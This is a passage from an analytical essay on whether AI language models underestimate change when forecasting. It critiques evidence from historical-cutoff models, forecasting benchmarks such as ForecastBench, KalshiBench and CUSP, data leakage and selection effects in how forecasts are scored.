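New words alone could account for much of the rise. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small Polish models on text up to 1918 and tested them on matched sentences containing either words from the period or words that became common later. For the largest model, the later words took about 3.1 more bits per byte than the older ones. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. At that rate, one new ten-letter word adds 31 bits, as much as the whole rise in the example of the 100-byte description. Kocur's models have at most 349 million parameters, and a larger model may predict the spelling of a new word more easily. Even so, descriptions of the 1950s and 1960s contain many words and names that appear in no text from 1930.

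Names raise a model's measured surprise even when the event was certain to happen. For example, Drinkall and colleagues' models could have assigned a probability near 1 to a country soon having a new leader and still assigned a very low probability to the leader's name.

Style has a large effect on the probability of a text too. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected answers that writers gave to questions between 1831 and 1930 and mixed them with wrong or modern-sounding ones. They counted the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. On questions that required filling a gap in a text, talkie chose the authentic answer 39.5% of the time, and its modern twin did so 18.2% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, more than five times as large as talkie, chose it 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But the best commercial models beat the historical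 ones when the models wrote their own answers, so a model can be good at writing what someone of the period would have said and still give that person's actual words a low probability.

For talkie, though, style probably explains the overall level of surprise better than its rise. The Times also described events from the 1850s in modern English, so its style should make events from every decade more surprising to a model trained only on text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly by rewriting 2,048 multiple-choice questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s. Accuracy rose by about four percentage points for GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM and fell by 12 for the modern model Qwen3-4B. talkie's accuracy rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant.

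Llama's results also suggest that language change alone doesn't explain the rise in surprise. English changed little between 2023 and 2025, yet Llama's surprise rose by 0.36 bits per byte for events after its cutoff, nearly as much as talkie's. The absence of those events from the training data may therefore be enough to cause most of such a rise. But the timelines contain only 38 events from after Llama's cutoff, so the 0.36 figure is a rough estimate.

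The choice of events adds a selection effect, because "On This Day" and the Wikipedia timelines list only events that happened and that editors later considered important. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster in 1930 gives a 10% chance to each of 100 possible upheavals, and ten of them happen. A newspaper looking back will list only those ten. Each carries 3.3 bits of surprise for the forecaster and none for someone who already knew the outcome, so the forecaster's surprise rises after 1930 even though the forecaster did not underestimate change. Detecting an underestimate would also require counting the 90 upheavals that did not happen.

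Talkie may still underestimate change, but the rise in surprise isn't evidence that it does. The levelling off after the 1960s is also hard to interpret. If surprise measured how far the world had moved from the model's expectations, it would probably have kept growing as the world moved further from 1930. It may have levelled off because later decades brought fewer new words per sentence, or because the model can still predict the grammar and most common words of a text whose content is mostly unfamiliar.

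### Text that leaked from later years

A historical model is only useful for testing forecasts if its training text doesn't describe the events being forecast. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms but missed some. When asked who was president in 1936, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, some with the wrong dates. The current version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

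Such leaks come from wrong dates in library catalogues, and from introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in an early version of their model, TypewriterLM, to a different cause. Catalogues often file every volume of a series under the year the series began. The model's information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 probably came from the Journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789. Its information that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 probably came from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882.

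The leaks are too few to affect average surprise much. They could distort a test of forecasts more, because later writers mention the most important events most often, and testers are likely to ask about those events. For example, a model trained on a stray footnote about the United Nations might seem to have predicted it.

Post-training can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues trained talkie to converse using examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period, but then used Anthropic's Claude models to grade its answers and chat with it. As a result, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles, the numbered lists popular on the web. The base model is therefore the safer choice for forecasts. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM's chat versions, building every example answer from words in a source published before 1914, apart from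 a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

### Forecasts that nobody has scored

People have informally asked talkie about the future. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answer was that a second world war is unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it also included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe and named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. The answer gives no probability, so it can't be scored. Talkie's training data included at least some text about the Second World War, so the answer also shows that leaked knowledge doesn't always appear in a model's answers.

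talkie's picture of 2026 includes railways across Europe, a billion Europeans, and steamships that take ten days between London and New York. This sounds like a plain failure to imagine change, but the details are odder than that. Europe has only about 740 million people, so the model expected too much growth. The steamships are too slow even for 1930, as the German liner Bremen had crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. Here talkie seems to have repeated an old fact from its training text, as Llama 2 and OLMo2 often did when asked about current affairs. A handful of chatbot answers can't establish a bias in either direction.

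A proper test would use questions that people could have asked in 1930, with a mix of "yes" and "no" outcomes. Newspapers then debated whether the United States would repeal Prohibition, which it did in 1933, and whether Britain and France would dig a tunnel under the Channel, which did not open until 1994. A tester could ask the base model whether each would happen by 1950 and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. Both answers follow the same question, so unfamiliar wording would matter much less than it does for raw surprise. Comparing the model's probabilities with how often the events happened, over a few hundred such questions, would show whether it had underestimated change.

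No such results seem to exist yet for talkie or TypewriterLM. Levine and colleagues say they will develop tests of how forecasts improve with a model's size and get worse over longer horizons, and Luo and colleagues leave "Retrospective Forecasting" to future work. Testers could also put the same question to models whose training data ends at different lengths of time before the event. Ranke-4B comes in versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT has one for every year from 1999 to 2024.

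A bad score would still be hard to interpret, because these models are weak by current standards. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a version comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, by the summer of 2026, but in September Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest historical models. If talkie forecast badly, the cause could be its small size, the errors in its scanned text or the age of that text. Comparing it with its modern twin can't show which, because the twin was trained on text about how the 20th century turned out. Testers would need historical models of several sizes with the same cutoff to see whether an underestimate of change shrinks as the models get better.

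## Forecasts of ordinary events after the cutoff

Nobody has yet scored the forecasts of models trained on text from before 1931, but several organizations regularly score those of current models. The best AI systems now predict political, economic and other everyday events about as accurately as expert human forecasters. They could still underestimate change, because a forecaster with that bias can earn a good average score.

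### The gap to expert forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of questions. Market questions come from prediction sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Dataset questions are yes-or-no questions that software generates from records of share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that superforecasters were still first in October 2025, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

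The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap had almost closed by July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between its score and the superforecasters' about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also had scores that were not statistically significantly different from the superforecasters'. On market questions, which often require judgment about new, one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

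The comparison is indirect, though, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. People and AI systems therefore answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust for question difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are competing with a "frozen human baseline". Its earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed to the superforecasters' clear lead on market questions, which has since disappeared. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but its objection is fair. Only 57 of the market questions the superforecasters answered have resolved, and the institute itself warns that its adjustment gets less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

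Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which its ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions at about the same time. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for it)

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20, equivalent to giving 41% to outcomes the Pros gave 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they improved to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer score is equivalent to giving 49.9% where the Pros gave 50%, but the sample is small enough that the true gap could be about six points in either direction.

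Only the best systems do this well. A team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by 12 points, and four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. The leading systems also search the news before they answer, so their scores measure how well a model can forecast with fresh evidence rather than from its training text alone.

### What an average score can hide

Suppose 15 of 100 questions resolve "yes", and a forecaster gives all 100 the same probability. The table shows the Brier scores for four such forecasters.

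| Probability given every time | All 100 questions | The 15 events that happened | The 85 that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.130 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.128 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.130 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who always says 10% expects too few events and the one who always says 20% expects too many, but both score 0.13. That is barely worse than the score for always giving the exact rate, and far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The average score therefore can't show whether a forecaster expects too few events or too many.

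Splitting the results by outcome helps because it shows how badly the first forecaster did on the events that happened, with a score of 0.81. But a high score on those events doesn't prove a bias, since a forecaster who correctly says 15% still scores 0.72 on them. As with the rock that never predicts change, the bias is visible only by comparing the average probability (10%) with the share of events that happened (15%).

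The main ForecastBench and Metaculus results give averages by question type, not by outcome. They are good evidence that the best systems forecast well, but little evidence of whether the remaining errors tend to underestimate or overestimate change.

### KalshiBench, split by outcome

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) introduced KalshiBench and tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. All the questions resolved in October or November 2025, after the models' cutoffs, and 40% resolved "yes". The models received only the question and the rules for settling it. They had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give the probability of "yes" from 0 to 100.

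Nel sorted each model's forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and measured the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of "yes" outcomes. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. It ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2, and Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident.

| Model | Calibration error | "No" answers | Probabilities of "yes" below 50% | Correct when the outcome was "yes" | Correct when the outcome was "no" |
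|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 191 | 177 | 57% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 204 | 42 | 45% | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 228 | 117 | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.30 | 211 | 70 | 44% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.40 | 231 | 1 | 36% | 85% |

The third and fourth columns suggest that most of these calibration errors are overstated. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once. It was almost certainly reporting confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes". Nel treated a "no" given with 90% confidence as a 90% chance of "yes", and so scored many good forecasts as very bad ones. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen seem to have misreported their probabilities in the same way, but less often. GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, but by much less than its calibration error of 0.40 suggests. Its stated confidence averaged 80%, and 65% of its answers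 were right.

Claude's numbers mostly match its answers, so its calibration error of 0.12 is more trustworthy. But about half of that error could be noise, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about 0.06 by chance on 300 questions split into ten groups.

All five models did much better on questions that resolved "no", but that alone doesn't show a bias against change. A forecaster who knew only that 40% of such questions resolve "yes" would sensibly answer "no" to all 300 and miss every event that happened. Claude's probabilities are a better guide to bias than its answers. It answered "yes" only 109 times, but its probabilities add up to about 133 "yes" outcomes. That is slightly more than the 121 that occurred, though the difference is small enough to be luck.

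Claude's clearest errors were in its most confident forecasts. It gave 36 events a probability below 10%. Its probabilities implied that about two of these would happen, but seven did. It gave another 20 events a probability above 90%, and only 14 happened. Claude was too sure both that unlikely events wouldn't happen and that likely ones would, which looks more like general overconfidence than a tendency to underestimate change.

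### A lean towards "no"

The best-known evidence that models expect too few events comes from *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, which tested Google's PaLM 2 in 2024. The model's training data ended in July 2022, and the researchers asked it about 78 events that Google employees were betting on in an internal prediction market on August 1, 2022. With a simple prompt, PaLM 2 scored 0.122 overall and the employees scored 0.133, where lower is better. But PaLM 2 did worse than the employees on events that happened (0.341 to 0.259) and better on events that didn't (0.050 to 0.090).

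The researchers concluded that the model's average score was good because it guessed that most events wouldn't happen. When they gave equal weight to events that happened and events that didn't, the employees scored better, at 0.175 compared with the model's 0.196. However, equal weighting penalizes accurate forecasts of rare events. In the example with 15 events out of 100, a forecaster who correctly says 15% would score 0.37, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

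The split scores also imply that about a quarter of the 78 events happened. PaLM 2's probabilities averaged 25%, which is close to that rate. The employees' averaged 33%, so they expected too many events.

Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence of a bias, but not a bias against change. The researchers reversed each question, so that "Candidate A becomes president" became "Candidate A does not become president". The two probabilities should add to 100%, but on average they came to 86%. PaLM 2 gave the original events 25% and their opposites 60%, although the opposites must have occurred about 75% of the time. The model gave low numbers whichever way the question was worded. If someone asked whether things would stay the same, this tendency would make it overestimate the chance of change.

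Newer models still contradict themselves in this way. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The model's Brier score was 0.152, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically summed to about 22 percentage points above or below 100%. The 22-point figure comes from squared errors, so it doesn't show whether the sums were usually too low or too high.

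Another of their results is evidence that GPT-5.1's forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. They tried Platt scaling, a standard correction that can move all the forecasts towards or away from the extremes and shift them up or down. If GPT-5.1 had consistently given events too little probability, an upward shift should have improved its score, but the correction made the score 1.7% worse. Training a smaller model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts did help, improving the Brier score by 9% and removing most of the contradictions. GPT-5.1's errors therefore seem to depend more on the particular question than on a general tendency to give events too little probability.

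### Why "no" is often the right answer

Most questions on prediction sites ask whether something will change by a deadline, such as whether a government will fall, a company will go public or a law will pass. Usually the change doesn't happen in time. In Metaculus's spring tournament for bots, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". A model that leans towards "no" may have correctly learned how such questions usually resolve.

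Developers sometimes also tell models to favor the status quo. Metaculus, for example, prompts its own bots to give it extra weight because "the world changes slowly most of the time" (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). If one of those bots underestimates change, the cause could be the prompt rather than its old training text.

"Yes" doesn't always mean change, either. If a question asks whether a minister will still be in office in June, "yes" means that nothing changed. More than a quarter of the questions in KalshiBench were about sport, where there is often no status quo. A proper test of bias against change would require labeling each question by whether "yes" means change, then comparing the probabilities with the outcomes separately for each label.

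### Do models repeat human errors?

Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a lean towards "yes" in three models. Spiro also compared the models' errors by topic with those of human forecasters on Metaculus before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The table shows the average error for each topic in percentage points. A positive number means that the forecast probabilities of "yes" were too high on average.

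| Topic | People before ChatGPT | Models | People after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +25 | +25 | −8 |
| Society | +13 | +17 | +3 |
| Health | −2 | +12 | +17 |
| Economics | 0 | +8 | +2 |
| Geopolitics | +7 | +7 | −7 |

Across the five topics, the models' errors correlated at 0.87 with the errors people made before ChatGPT. This correlation is Spiro's main evidence for the claim that the models inherited human biases. If the claim is right, the direction of a model's errors depends on what people wrote, not only on how old the text is. On these questions, the inherited biases would have pushed the models towards expecting too many events.

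But a correlation based on five points is weak evidence, and this one just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). It also depends heavily on one topic, technology, which had only 16 questions in the earlier period. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.55. After ChatGPT's release the correlation was −0.28, but that period had only 6 to 19 questions per topic, so the change could easily be due to chance.

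A simpler explanation than inherited bias is that the people and the models were answering many of the same questions. If an unusually large number of plausible technology events happened not to occur, both groups would appear to have overestimated their likelihood, even if neither had learned from the other. A better test would compare the models' errors on one set of questions with people's errors on a different set.

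### When added news helps and when it hurts

If old knowledge were the main problem, recent news should improve a model's forecasts. Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested this in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* on 150 questions from January to July 2025. They asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each question twice, once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts published before the question was created. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

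| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

News helped most in finance and hurt most in entertainment. Over all six topics, accuracy hardly changed, from 64% to 62%. Each topic had only 25 questions, so a single question changes a model's accuracy on that topic by four percentage points, and the smaller differences mean little.

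The Brier scores from this study are harder to trust. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but got a Brier score of 0.40, worse than always saying 50%. It may have reported its confidence in its answers instead of the probability of each event, as GPT-5.2 apparently did on KalshiBench.

Karkar and Chopra describe several cases in which news turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on June 13, but switched to "yes" after reading about record highs and analysts raising their targets. Another question asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model first predicted "no" with 85% confidence, then changed to "yes" after reading headlines suggesting that such a rise was likely. In both cases the news made the model predict too much change.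 A model that treats reporters' speculation as evidence will predict events that don't happen.

In a third case, an ambiguous name caused the problem. A model at first correctly predicted that applications to an academic programme called MATS would open in March. The news excerpts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its answer to fit the trucking show's calendar.

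Karkar and Chopra chose these examples to illustrate types of error and split their scores by topic, not by outcome, so their results don't show how often news pushes forecasts too far towards change. But the examples fit Zhang and Stadie's finding that a single invented article could shift most of the forecasts that had disagreed with it. Better search tools may help, since the leading systems on ForecastBench filter search results for relevance instead of just pasting ten excerpts into a prompt.

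### How leaked answers distort tests on past questions

A test on past questions overstates a model's forecasting ability if the model has already learned the answers. Some of Spiro's questions resolved as early as 2019, well before the models' training data ended. Spiro flagged 154 of the 568 questions (27%) as likely leaks because all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%. Without those questions, Claude Sonnet's Brier score rose from 0.161 to 0.212 and GPT-4o's rose from 0.183 to 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

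This filter probably removes too much, because some of the flagged questions were easy. The human forecasters made their predictions before the outcomes, so leaks couldn't have helped them, yet their score also got worse without the flagged questions, from 0.084 to 0.100. The models' true forecasting ability probably lies between their scores with and without the filter.

Leaks can also hide a bias against change. A model trained on reports of a surprising election result will give that result a high probability, even if it would have given it a low probability without them. Good performance on past upheavals is therefore weak evidence against such a bias unless the tester can rule out leaks.

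Web search can also give a model information from after the question was written. Karkar and Chopra told their search tool to return only articles from before each question's creation date, but it sometimes returned later ones, which they had to remove. Yuan and colleagues limited both the publication date and the date of the last update, because a website can add new information to an old page. They also blocked prediction markets, whose prices would have given the model other people's forecasts.

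The choice of questions can also reveal answers, a problem that Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, and one of them is whether something will happen by 2030. That question can have resolved early only if the event happened or became impossible. If most such questions resolved "yes", a well-calibrated forecaster would look too cautious, and one who always said "yes" would look very accurate.

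The safest method is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) did this for all 104 matches of the tournament, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. Before each match, every model searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. This rules out leaked outcomes, but a football match has no status quo, so even perfect results would not show whether a model expects too little change.

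## Forecasts of when scientific advances will arrive

Unlike a football match, a scientific problem has a status quo, because it stays unsolved until someone solves it. When a model forecasts the date of a solution, its error has a direction as well as a size. If a model predicts a result in 2029 and it appears in 2025, the date error (predicted date minus true date) is plus four years, so the forecast was too late.

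Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested how well six models could date recent scientific advances. All six gave dates that were too late on average, by between 5 and 36 months. These results don't clearly show that models underestimate change, because the test includes only advances that happened, which can make even a perfect forecaster look more than a year late.

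### Four kinds of question

The test, called CUSP, covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight fields. Most come from papers in Nature, Science and Cell. The AI advances come from lists of popular papers and from benchmark leaderboards. The researchers dated each paper by its first appearance in any of several databases, including preprint servers.

GPT-4o turned the papers' abstracts into questions, and xAI's Grok-3 removed those that were vague or didn't match the abstract, leaving 17,429. One paper, from December 2025, described compounds that favour one step over another in the signalling cycle of the mu opioid receptor, which morphine and fentanyl act on. In mice, one of the compounds made both drugs relieve pain better and for longer without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart.

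GPT-5.4 did badly on this paper:

- Asked whether anyone would show this by December 2025, it answered "no", because the base rate for "this exact finding" was low.
- Asked about an altered claim, in which the compounds did not improve or prolong pain relief, it answered "yes". CUSP counts this as wrong.
- Asked to choose the most likely approach from four options, it picked the wrong one.
- Asked for a date, it gave November 2029, almost four years too late.

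A fourth kind of question asked the model to propose a method of its own, which another model then graded.

The table gives the results for advances that came after each model's cutoff. Guessing would get 50% of the yes-or-no questions right and 25% of the multiple-choice ones.

| Model | Cutoff | Yes-or-no | Choice of approach | Average predicted date | Mean date error (months) | Median date error (months) |
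|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | 45% | 43% | Jul 2025 | +4.9 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 49% | 79% | Aug 2026 | +9.5 | +6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan 2025 | 53% | 70% | Jun 2026 | +12.6 | +13.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jul 2024 | 48% | 59% | Aug 2026 | +15.7 | +10.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Jun 2024 | 53% | 47% | Jun 2027 | +25.6 | +12.0 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | 52% | 53% | Feb 2028 | +35.9 | +26.0 |

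The age of the training text doesn't explain these errors. Llama 3.3 has the second-oldest cutoff and made the least late forecasts, while GPT-4o, whose cutoff is only two months earlier, made the most late. The cutoff used for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also doubtful, because its training data run to July 2025 and may include some of the advances that the test counts as new to the model.

The models were much better at choosing the right approach from a list of options, but those questions don't test whether a model expects an advance to come soon. When the models had to propose a method themselves, even GPT-5.4 averaged 5.0 out of 10, and 3.3 for how closely its proposals matched what the scientists had done.

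### Why the yes-or-no scores are near chance

The correct answer to every original yes-or-no question is "yes", because the questions describe published results. To balance them, GPT-4o wrote altered claims whose answer is "no", often by raising a number. For example, one paper reported a one-micrometre film that blocks electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels, and GPT-4o changed the figure to 75.

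A forecaster who gives the same answer to both versions gets one right and one wrong, for a score of 50%. Most sensible forecasters would do this, since hardly anyone could have predicted that the film would reach 70 decibels but not 75. A score near chance is therefore weak evidence of poor forecasting. The answer key is also questionable, because an altered claim counts as false if the abstract doesn't support it, even if another laboratory achieved it. Even when the models could search the whole web, including the papers themselves, GPT-5.4 got only 60% right and GPT-4o 78%.

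Most of the models tended to give the same answer regardless of the claim. Llama 3.3 answered "yes" to 93% of the real claims and 91% of the altered ones, while gpt-oss-20b did so for 18% and 22%. Claude and GPT-4o also leaned towards "no", GPT-5.4 leaned towards "yes", and DeepSeek was balanced. These answers therefore show no shared tendency to underestimate scientific progress.

GPT-5.4's yes-or-no answers also contradict its predicted dates. Each real claim had the month in which the advance appeared as its deadline, and GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 64% of them. If a "yes" means that the advance was more likely than not by that month, about 64% of its predicted dates for those advances should have been on time or early. But its predicted dates were a median of 14 months late across all the advances, including those from before its cutoff.

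DeepSeek R1 made the same mistake on a single question. It gave a 70% chance that a language model of limited size would reach certain scores on three benchmarks by August 2025. One did, but when asked for the date, R1 predicted July 2026. The date a model predicts is therefore a poor guide to the probability it would give for a particular deadline.

### Favourite dates

Wu and colleagues found that many of the models gave certain dates again and again. Llama 3.3's answers clustered around the middle of 2025, and the researchers warn that such clustering can make a model's forecasts look better than they are.

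To calculate how much better, suppose the advances are spread evenly over the test's 27 months and a forecaster always answers "July 2025". The date score in the table is e^(−0.1d), where d is the number of months between the predicted and true dates. An exact answer scores 1, and each month of error lowers the score by about a tenth.

| Measure | Llama 3.3 | Always "July 2025" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean date error | +4.9 months | +5.0 months |
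| Within 3 months | 25% | 26% |
| Within 6 months | 46% | 48% |
| Within 12 months | 75% | 78% |
| Date score | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Llama 3.3 had the highest date score of the six models, but it did slightly worse than a forecaster who ignores the question. Its small error shows only that the date it predicted most often fell within the period the researchers happened to study.

Four of the models have training cutoffs within the test period. All four had lower date scores for advances from before their cutoffs than for later ones, although their training data might have covered the earlier advances. gpt-oss-20b scored 0.13 for earlier advances and 0.34 for later ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.23 and 0.27. The wording of the questions probably contributed. The opioid question asked when the model would "predict a method will be developed", which implies that nobody has developed it yet. A model that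 answers on that premise will give a date after what it treats as the present, so its error will be larger for older advances. Failing to recognize that an advance has already happened is different from expecting change too late.

### Search limited to earlier material

If the models forecast advances too late because they had forgotten or overlooked earlier research, giving them that research should help. Wu and colleagues tested this on 500 of the advances. They first let the models search only for material from before their cutoffs, then let them search with no date limit. The table gives the date scores for advances made after each model's cutoff.

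| Model | No search | Search up to the cutoff | Unlimited search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Earlier material helped only a little, and only DeepSeek's improvement was statistically significant. Any honest forecaster would show the remaining difference between the last two columns, which the researchers call a "forecasting gap", because a model with unlimited search can look up the paper's publication date. Claude's 0.39 is more puzzling, and suggests that the model often failed to find the published paper or didn't accept it as the answer.

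GPT-4o improved more, with its average miss falling from 34 months to 21 when it could search only material from before its cutoff. Some of this improvement may come from later information leaking into the search results despite the date limit. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because the search engine ranks old pages by what people later found important.

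### Better timing in AI

The models' date scores were much higher for advances in AI, averaging 0.46 across the six models. Medicine was the next best of the named fields, with an average of 0.29, and chemistry averaged 0.19. Wu and colleagues suggest that the timing of progress in AI is more predictable.

The models may instead score higher in AI because they predict faster progress there than in other fields. Every advance in the test appeared within the same 27 months. A model that predicts most AI results within a year or two and most chemistry results within five will score higher in AI, even if it can't predict which AI results will come first. Llama 3.3 fits this explanation, since it gave similar dates whatever the subject and scored 0.55 in AI and between 0.45 and 0.52 in the other fields. The scores by field also don't show whether the predicted dates in AI were too early or too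 late.

### Why a perfect forecaster would look late

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a selection effect for events without a fixed date. At any moment, events that came early make up a larger share of those that have already happened than they will of the full set. Someone who checks forecasts against only the events that have happened so far will conclude that the forecaster expected them too late.

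Lehmann's example is a set of earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008, covering the next 30 years. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the survey had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. The Ridgecrest forecast already looks too low, but nobody can count the low forecasts for many other places as correct until 2038, even though those places have had no such earthquake so far.

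Lehmann also simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities of 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed, when they matched the outcomes almost exactly. Of 2,018 events on Metaculus, only 35 had happened before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points. Every advance in CUSP's date questions had already happened.

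Suppose that scientists are working on 100 possible advances when a model's training data end. Each advance that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving in any coming month, and the average wait is 36 months. The waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, so about half of the advances will arrive within 36 × ln 2, or about 25 months. A forecaster who knows this distribution and has to name one date for each advance will say 25 months after the training data end.

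After 24 months, a tester collects the advances that have arrived. There should be about 49 of them, and their average wait is

36 − 24 / (e^(24/36) − 1) = 10.7 months

The perfect forecaster therefore seems to predict advances 14 months too late on average. Its forecast is too late for every advance in the test, because they all arrived within 24 months. The test doesn't include the other 51 advances, which will take an average of 60 months, so the same forecast is 35 months too early for them on average.

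### How much of the lateness this could explain

Wu and colleagues report the plain difference between predicted and true dates, without adjusting for advances that had not yet happened. They limit the main results to advances from after each model's cutoff, which is necessary for a test of forecasting. But this strengthens the selection effect for newer models, because less time passes between their cutoffs and the end of the test. GPT-5.4 had only seven months, so its predictions could hardly be more than seven months too early but could be years too late.

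The table repeats the calculation for each model's own period, once with an average wait of 12 months and once with 36.

| Model | Months from cutoff to end of test | Mean date error | Perfect forecaster, 12-month wait | Perfect forecaster, 36-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | +9.5 | +5.2 | +21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | +12.6 | +2.6 | +18.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 | +15.7 | +1.0 | +15.9 |
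| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | +25.6 | +0.7 | +15.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | +4.9 | −0.5 | +13.1 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | +35.9 | −2.5 | +11.1 |

(The test contains nothing from the first two months after GPT-4o's cutoff, and the calculation allows for that.)

If the true average wait was 12 months, all six models expected the advances too late. If it was 36 months, only gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4o expected them too late, while DeepSeek R1 was about right and GPT-5.4, Claude and Llama 3.3 expected them too early. CUSP can't show which average is closer to the truth, because that depends on how many similar advances had not arrived by March 2026.

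The waits could well be long, because the questions are very specific. Scientists could have made opioids safer in many ways, and they were unlikely to publish this particular one by a given month. GPT-5.4's reason for answering "no" was therefore good. Paleka and colleagues found the same problem in a data set of questions that researchers had generated from news reports. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimated that over 90% of the questions in the data set were ones nobody would have asked beforehand.

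Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o have nearly the same cutoff and answered questions about the same advances, but Llama's average prediction was 19 months after the cutoff and GPT-4o's was 52. At least one of them must be badly wrong about the pace of science. Llama's smaller error doesn't make it the better forecaster, because the questions covered only advances that had already happened, which favours early predictions.

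Training a model to do well on such a list would teach it to predict that every advance will arrive soon. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) argues more generally that judging forecasters only on cases with a certain kind of outcome encourages them to overstate the probability of that outcome.

### Comparisons with people

Human forecasters who answered the same questions would be subject to the same selection effect, so comparing the models with them could help. But human forecasts may be biased towards early dates.

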